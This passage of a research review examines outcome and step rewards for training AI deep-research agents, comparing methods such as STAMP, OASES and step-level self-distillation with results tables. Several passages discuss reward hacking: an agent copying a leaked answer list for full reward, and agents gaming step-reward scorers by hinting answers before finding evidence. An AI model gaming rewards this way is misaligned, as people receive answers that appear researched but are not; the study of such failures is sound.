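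The team built three such environments, covering general web search, company filings and scientific literature. Local search cut the cost of search services from $4,548 to $17.52 and the waiting time per run from 186 seconds to 0.8 seconds. When tested on the live web, agents trained with local search improved from 27.5% accuracy before training to 38.2%, compared with 35.4% for agents trained with live search.

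DR-Tulu2-4B was trained from Qwen3.5-4B with reinforcement learning alone, without imitating a stronger model. It averaged 49.3 across ten tests, compared with 39.6 for the strongest earlier open deep-research agent it was compared with. It scored 44.6% on BrowseComp. Deng and colleagues measured 53.2% for Qwen3.5-4B before they trained it, so the two set-ups evidently differ too much to compare the scores directly.

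The team was surprised to find that agents trained with a weaker search engine searched more persistently and did better on the live web than those trained with a stronger one. One possible reason is that a strong search engine often finds the answer at once, so the agent gets little practice in continuing after a failed search.

Generated questions can still produce wrong marks. The same agent writes each question and its verifier, so if the agent misreads a document, that mistake can affect the marking of every attempt at the question.

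### Are outcome labels enough in principle?

Researchers compared rewards for answers with rewards for steps in mathematics before deep-research agents existed. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes two early studies. Uesato and colleagues (2022) suggested that feedback on steps might catch errors that outcome training misses. Lightman and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 human labels on individual solution steps. With these labels, their system solved 78% of a test set of competition problems, well above the result with outcome labels alone. But Gupta and Joshi put the share of faulty labels in this collection at about 20%.

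The results may not carry over to web research. A reader can usually check a line of algebra from the lines above it, but the value of a search depends on what is on the web.

Later theoretical papers examine whether outcome labels contain enough information to learn from. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) explains that the learner can read every step of a run but has to infer from the outcomes which steps were valid. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) show how to do this if a run's total reward is the sum of hidden rewards for its steps. A program looks for step rewards that add up to the observed totals. A kind of search that is common in successful runs and rare in failed ones gets a high value.

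Jia and colleagues prove that, if the recorded runs cover enough different situations, learning from total rewards is no harder than learning from step rewards, "up to polynomial factors" in the length of a run, but those factors can be large. Their error bound grows with the length of a run to the power of 1.5 and shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. If runs become three times as long, keeping the bound the same takes 27 times as many runs, other things being equal.

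*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that step labels have an advantage when no step is redundant. For n steps, outcome labels then require roughly n / ln n times as many examples, or about 4.8 times as many for twelve steps. This is compatible with Jia and colleagues' result, which rests on different assumptions and allows for a factor of this size.

Both results concern how much data it takes to learn from outcome labels. By that standard copying the leaked answer is a complete success, so neither result deals with run D. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that a model that learns to predict outcomes will also learn to track whether the steps are correct only if the outcome depends closely on the steps. In deep research this dependence is often weak, as the TELBench team found when it counted process errors behind right answers.

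## Can rewards for single steps repair the signal?

In the museum example, run C found the right page and then misread it, and the outcome reward penalized the search as heavily as the misreading. A *process reward* scores single steps, so training could avoid penalizing the search. Its designer has to work out what each step was worth and decide which parts of the run get the credit, which researchers call *credit assignment*. If the designer only added a bonus for a good search to the run's total reward, GRPO would spread it over the whole run, including the misreading.

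### Crediting the search that found the evidence

Xu and colleagues, whose *STAMP* paper counted the useful steps in failed runs, also propose a remedy. Each of their training questions comes with an *evidence graph*, which lists the hidden names an agent has to discover and the relations between them. For the shipyard question, it would include Olsen, the *Solveig* and Brandt, and relations such as Olsen having cooked on the *Solveig*. The agent never sees the graph. After each run, the credit is worked out as follows:

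1. A judge model, GPT-5.1, checks which pages cited in the final answer support a name or relation in the graph.
2. Each supported name or relation is worth 0.03, which the program divides equally among the pages that support it.
3. Each page's share goes to the step that first turned up its address.
4. The program adds up the credit for each step, to a maximum of 0.10.

The algorithm then adjusts the run's advantage A at each step:

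- if A is positive, new advantage = A × (1 + credit)
- if A is negative, new advantage = A × (1 − credit)

Suppose run C cites the museum's history page, and the search that found it has a credit of 0.06. The penalty for that search shrinks from −0.77 to −0.72, while the penalty for the misreading stays at −0.77. In run A, the reward for a search with the same credit rises from +1.29 to +1.37. The adjustment is small by design and never turns a penalty into a reward. It has no effect when all eight runs fail and every advantage is zero.

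Xu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 2,600 generated questions, with and without this adjustment.

| Test | Outcome reward only | With STAMP |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 18.9% | 20.9% |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 30.8% | 36.3% |
| xbench-DS | 70.0% | 73.0% |

These gains come to about 25 questions on BrowseComp, 16 on BrowseComp-ZH and 3 on xbench-DS, but they depend on the settings. With 0.01 per fact instead of 0.03, or a cap of 0.05 or 0.15 instead of 0.10, the agent did worse on BrowseComp than with the outcome reward alone. The team compared these settings on the same tests it used for its main results, so the reported gains are probably somewhat too high.

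Crediting steps carelessly can also lower scores. When the team replaced the judge with a program that looked for matching words, the BrowseComp score fell to 15.6%. Crediting every step that came across a supporting page, instead of only the first, removed nearly all of the gain on BrowseComp-ZH.

### Does it matter which step gets the credit?

Huang and colleagues tested the choice of signal and the choice of step separately. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on 14,000 questions, each divided into subquestions with labelled supporting passages, and compared three signals:

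- *Coverage* is the share of subquestions for which the agent has retrieved all the supporting passages.
- *Coverage with dependencies* counts a subquestion only once the agent has also covered the ones it builds on. If an agent found the list of yards that repaired the *Solveig* before it found Olsen, the list would count only after it found Olsen.
- *Answer match* changes from 0 to 1 when a retrieved document first contains the reference answer.

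A search earns credit only if it raises the signal above its previous maximum, so repeating a search earns nothing. The team either added the credit to the reward for the whole run or applied it only to the query that earned it. In the second case, the algorithm first compared the search with those at the same point in other attempts. The table shows average word-level F1 on seven question sets. Training with the outcome reward alone gave 51.3.

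| Signal | Bonus for the whole run | Credit for the query |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 52.6 | 54.3 |
| Coverage with dependencies | 52.8 | 53.0 |
| Answer match | 52.7 | 53.5 |

To test whether credit has to go to the right search, the team shuffled it among attempts at the same question. The total credit stayed the same, but F1 fell from 54.3 to 52.2 for coverage and from 53.5 to 50.4 for answer match. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that credit assignment matters.

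Huang and colleagues got a higher F1 when they applied coverage credit only in groups with differing outcome rewards (54.0, nearly the full gain) than when they applied it only in groups with identical outcome rewards (52.1). This is surprising because researchers often justify step rewards by pointing to groups with identical outcome rewards, from which the model otherwise learns nothing.

They also measured the research itself, on 1,200 separate questions. Average coverage rose from 27.5% to 32.0%, with hardly any more searches. But at the same level of coverage, the agent's answers weren't consistently better than before. The training seems to have taught the agent to find more evidence but not to use it better, so it might not fix run C's misreading.

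### Measuring answerability after each search

Labelled evidence is expensive to produce. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OASES*, need only the reference answer. After each search, their program has the same model answer the question from what it has gathered so far. It scores this interim answer by its word overlap with the reference answer, and rewards the search for any improvement:

reward for search t = α × (γₜ − γₜ₋₁)

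Here γₜ is the interim score after search t, γ₀ is the score before any search, and α is a weight, normally 0.5. The final answer still receives its own outcome reward. Suppose the interim scores in one run are 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8.

| Search | Score before | Score after | Gain | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

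The gains add up to 0.7, the last score minus the first. This is a *telescoping* sum, in which each score in between is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out.

The interim scores can be noisy. One of the team's questions asks for the birthday of the director of *The Opposite of Sex*. The correct answer is April 14, 1955. The first search found the director's name, Don Roos, and the score rose from 0.33 to 0.67 as the interim answer changed from "April 20, 1962" to "April 14, 1950". The search was useful, but the size of its reward depended on how many words a wrong date happened to share with the right one.

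The model must also be able to answer from incomplete evidence, and training it only to search can weaken this ability. In one run, a model trained that way gave the right final answer but got every interim answer wrong. For one of them, it copied a population figure from an example in the prompt, although it had already retrieved the correct answer. The team therefore trains the model on its interim answers too.

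With a seven-billion-parameter model, *OASES* averaged 50.0 F1 on five question sets, compared with 45.9 for the best competing method, R1-Searcher. Less than half of that lead may come from step rewards and interim-answer training. On HotpotQA, *OASES* scored 60.6 and R1-Searcher 55.6, but a version of *OASES* with neither feature scored 58.4. Versions that kept the step rewards but didn't train the model that gave the interim answers scored lower still, between 57.1 and 57.7, even when that model was GPT-4o.

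### What telescoping guarantees

Because the gains telescope, the total reward for searching depends only on the first and last interim scores. An agent can't earn more by making extra searches, or by losing track of the answer and finding it again. If its score goes from 0.3 to 0.8, back to 0.3, then back to 0.8, the gains are 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, for a total of 0.5. A rule that rewarded every rise and ignored every fall would give a total of 1.0.

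*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains a 1999 theorem that adding differences of this kind doesn't change which strategies are best, even if the scores are poor, provided that the score counts as zero once the run has ended. *OASES* doesn't meet this condition. If it did, the program would subtract the final 0.8 when the agent answers, and the gains would total −0.1 whatever the agent had found, so they would affect when the agent was rewarded but not by how much.

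*OASES* lets the agent keep the 0.8, so the total reward for a run with T searches is

total = score of the final answer + α × (γ_T − γ₀)

If the last interim answer always scores the same as the final answer, the best strategy is still to get the final answer right. If the two scores differ, an agent can earn up to 0.5 for a run that ends in a wrong answer. This is arguably good, because it could give run C some reward for its search. *OASES* also keeps changing the scoring model, and *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that the standard guarantee doesn't directly cover such changes.

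Telescoping doesn't guarantee that the agent did any research. In run B, the model knew the year from the start, so γ₀ is already 1 and cannot rise. Its one search earns no step reward, and searches that checked the other two clues would earn none either. Run D goes from 0 to 1, the largest possible gain, when it finds the leaked list. *OASES* would therefore add 0.5 to the run's outcome reward and assign it to the search for the question's wording. The information-gain measure in TRACE has the same weakness.

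*IG-Search* (2026) partly corrects for answers the model already remembers. It compares the probability the model assigns to the right answer given the retrieved documents with the probability it assigns given random documents. A remembered answer should be probable in both cases, so the search gets little credit. A search that retrieves a leaked answer still gets a lot of credit.

### Comparing the agent with a better-informed copy

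Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2026), whose paper is also called *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, use the model to assess its own steps. First, DeepSeek-V3.2 collects about five short pieces of evidence from the web for each training question. When a run fails, a copy of the agent's model reads this evidence and the agent's wrong answer. The program then calculates how likely this copy would have been to take each of the agent's steps. For an ordinary failed run, it changes the penalty as follows:

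new penalty = old penalty × (agent's probability of the step / copy's probability of the step)

The multiplier can't exceed 1.2. Suppose the agent gave a query a probability of 0.2 and the better-informed copy gives it 0.4. The penalty halves, from −0.77 to about −0.39. If the probabilities were swapped, the cap would limit the penalty to −0.92. Real probabilities for whole steps are much smaller, but the multiplier depends only on their ratio.

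This method, *step-level self-distillation*, raised an eight-billion-parameter model's scores from 13.6% to 15.7% on BrowseComp, from 47.3% to 49.3% on GAIA, and from 69.8% to 73.0% on FRAMES, another set of multi-step questions. After 100 training steps, the agent did better than one trained for 200 steps on the outcome reward alone.

Training the agent to imitate the copy directly would be simpler, but it did worse than outcome rewards. On a sample of training questions, the model averaged 17.7 steps without the evidence and 3.5 with it. An agent trained to imitate the copy also searched less, and scored 11.8% on a subset of BrowseComp, compared with 12.8% for outcome rewards and 14.5% for the full method. When the copy saw only the wrong answer and none of the evidence, the score was 12.4%. The method needs no separate reward model during training, but a capable model must gather the evidence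 beforehand.

It also leaves successful runs alone, so runs B and D would keep their full reward.

### Scoring queries by similarity

*SubSearch* (Petcu, Kanoulas and de Rijke, 2026) trains an agent with rewards that require neither labelled evidence nor a judge model. The agent can split a question into smaller ones. An embedding model, which turns text into vectors, measures how closely each smaller question matches the documents it retrieves, and whether the smaller questions together cover the original without repeating each other. The team calls these rewards "intrinsic" because they need no outside annotator.

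*SubSearch* scores single steps, but the program averages those scores over the whole run and adds the average to the reward only if the final answer is wrong. A good query and a bad one in the same failed run therefore get the same advantage.

With a three-billion-parameter model, *SubSearch* matched the reference answer exactly on 36.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 29.7% for Search-R1. Instructing the model to split questions, without the new rewards, gave 30.2%, so nearly all of the gain came from the rewards. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, another set of multi-hop questions, the score rose from 27.4% to 35.1%, but the instructions alone reached 33.4%. With a version of the model already trained to follow instructions, *SubSearch* scored below the matching version of Search-R1 on all seven question sets.

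Similarity is also a weak sign of progress. On the shipyard question, a query about brass bands in hill towns would match a page about any such band, including hundreds with no connection to a ship's cook.

### Better research or only better answers?

Each study reports higher answer accuracy, but only some measured the research or tested the agent on long tasks.

| Design | Source of the credit | Outcome reward only → with step rewards | Measure of the research | BrowseComp |
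|---|---|---|---|---|
| *STAMP* | Cited pages that support known facts | 18.9% → 20.9%, BrowseComp | Share of relations confirmed during training | Yes |
| *OASES* | Rise in the interim answer's score | 58.4 → 60.6 F1, HotpotQA | None | No |
| Huang and colleagues | Labelled evidence retrieved | 51.3 → 54.3 F1, seven sets | Evidence coverage on separate questions | No |
| Step-level self-distillation | Better-informed copy of the model | 13.6% → 15.7%, BrowseComp | Examples and query counts | Yes |
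| *SubSearch* | Similarity of queries and documents | 30.2% → 36.2%, HotpotQA | None | No |

The two measures of evidence in the table are encouraging but close to what the agents were rewarded for. For example, *STAMP* kept a clear lead in confirmed relations throughout training, but those relations also earn credit. None of the five studies checked whether fewer right answers rested on faulty steps after training. Automated audits couldn't settle this yet, because DRIFT missed the first error in at least three-quarters of faulty runs.

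The tests without BrowseComp also involve much shorter runs. Huang and colleagues limited their agent to four turns, while the self-distilled agent averaged 39 turns on BrowseComp. BrowseComp-Plus would allow a better experiment because its labels let an evaluator measure both accuracy and evidence recall on long runs. *Self-Credit* (2026), which proposes another way to reweight steps, already tests on it.

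### Objections to step rewards

A list of known evidence may leave out good routes to the answer. On the shipyard question, an agent might find Harsund through Brandt and then confirm the ferry repair without ever learning Olsen's name. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their graph doesn't contain every valid path. In *STAMP* this does little harm, because a step without credit simply keeps the run's ordinary advantage. It could do more harm with Huang and colleagues' credit, which is negative for searches that find less labelled evidence than those in other attempts. *ABSeeker* (2026) starts every step at a score of 1.0 so that reasonable exploration isn't penalized. It also lowers the score of a step that wrongly dismisses a correct clue, even if the run succeeds, which a plain outcome reward can't do.

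A more serious objection is that agents can game step rewards. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if a reward favours steps that merely look plausible, a model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models*, point out that if the scorer can read the agent's reasoning, the agent can raise its score by hinting at an answer before it has any evidence. *OASES* is vulnerable to this because its interim answers draw on the reasoning as well as the retrieved pages. An agent could write "probably Harsund" after its first search, and the interim answer could repeat it.

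Wang and colleagues therefore give the scorer only the question and the retrieved documents, and measure the probability it assigns to the reference answer. A search also gets credit for later progress, because it may have made that progress possible. To keep useless searches from sharing this credit, a search that returns no new documents gets no positive credit. The share of exactly matching answers was 1.0 percentage point higher than with outcome rewards alone for a three-billion-parameter model, and 4.8 points higher for a seven-billion-parameter one. The agents could make at most three searches per question. Like *OASES*, the method would still give a large reward to a search that found a leaked answer.

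Safeguards can also interfere with telescoping. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, three searches change the score by +4, −3 and 0, for a net gain of 1. If the program limits each change to 2 in either direction, the changes become +2, −2 and 0, which sum to 0, so the first search loses all its credit. Adding up the changes before limiting them avoids this.

None of the five studies in the table reports a direct test for gaming. Xu and colleagues checked their judge against human reviewers, who agreed with it on about 96% of names and 97% of relations. But the 200 runs they reviewed came from the model before reinforcement learning, when it could not yet have learned the judge's weaknesses.

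A step reward may also pull the agent away from the real task. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that frequent rewards without the telescoping form can change which strategy is best if they are poorly specified. One defence is to keep the rewards small. In Huang and colleagues' whole-run version, the bonus is at most 0.25, so a fully correct answer always outranks a completely wrong one. On saved runs, the bonus reversed the order of only 0.6% to 1.5% of pairs of attempts whose answer scores differed, depending on the signal.

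These methods vary a lot in how much computation they add. Step-level self-distillation added about 5% to the time for each training step, and the interim answers in *OASES* made up 15% of the text the model generated. *STAMP* needs a judge to read up to 15 cited pages per run, and its training takes 41,600 runs (2,600 questions, eight attempts each, two passes through the data).

### Step rewards under equal conditions

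Teams that propose a new reward also choose the settings for the methods they compare it with. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, had no method of their own to promote. They ran Search-R1's outcome reward and three methods that give credit to single steps, using the same code and the same 9,000 training questions. The first, GiGPO, compares steps taken in similar situations in different runs. The second, Tree-GRPO, splits a run into branches and compares the branches' outcomes. The third, IGPO, is closely related to *OASES* and rewards a search when it makes the right answer more probable.

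The outcome reward had the highest average accuracy in three of the five combinations of model and tool format. IGPO was especially unreliable. It scored 49.1% against the outcome reward's 49.5% on Qwen3-8B, but only 29.7% against 45.5% on an older base model. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a weaker model's probabilities are a poor measure of whether a search helped. *KnowGPO* (2026) adds that long, noisy contexts can bias these probabilities, which would matter more on BrowseComp.

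Adding missing documents to the collection raised scores by 2 to 6 points, more than the differences between the training methods. The 2018 copy of Wikipedia that many of these studies use lacked evidence for 3,321 of the training questions. The outcome-trained agent still got 1,697 of those right at least once during training, presumably often from memory.

Zhao and colleagues also measured how the agents searched on 2,000 questions with labelled evidence. In the table, *overlap* is how much an agent's searches repeated one another.

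| Method | Recall before training | Recall after | Overlap before | Overlap after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 41.7% | 37.2% | 7.9% | 4.2% | 64.0% |
| GiGPO | 40.0% | 49.6% | 7.6% | 10.5% | 63.5% |
| IGPO | 43.6% | 43.1% | 36.0% | 40.2% | 66.1% |
| Tree-GRPO | 42.6% | 39.8% | 8.7% | 26.5% | 59.5% |

All three kinds of step credit made the searches more repetitive, and only GiGPO improved recall. Zhao and colleagues conclude that step credit can over-correct an agent, improving one part of its searching at the expense of another. The agent trained with GiGPO found a third more of the evidence than the outcome-trained agent but answered slightly fewer questions correctly.
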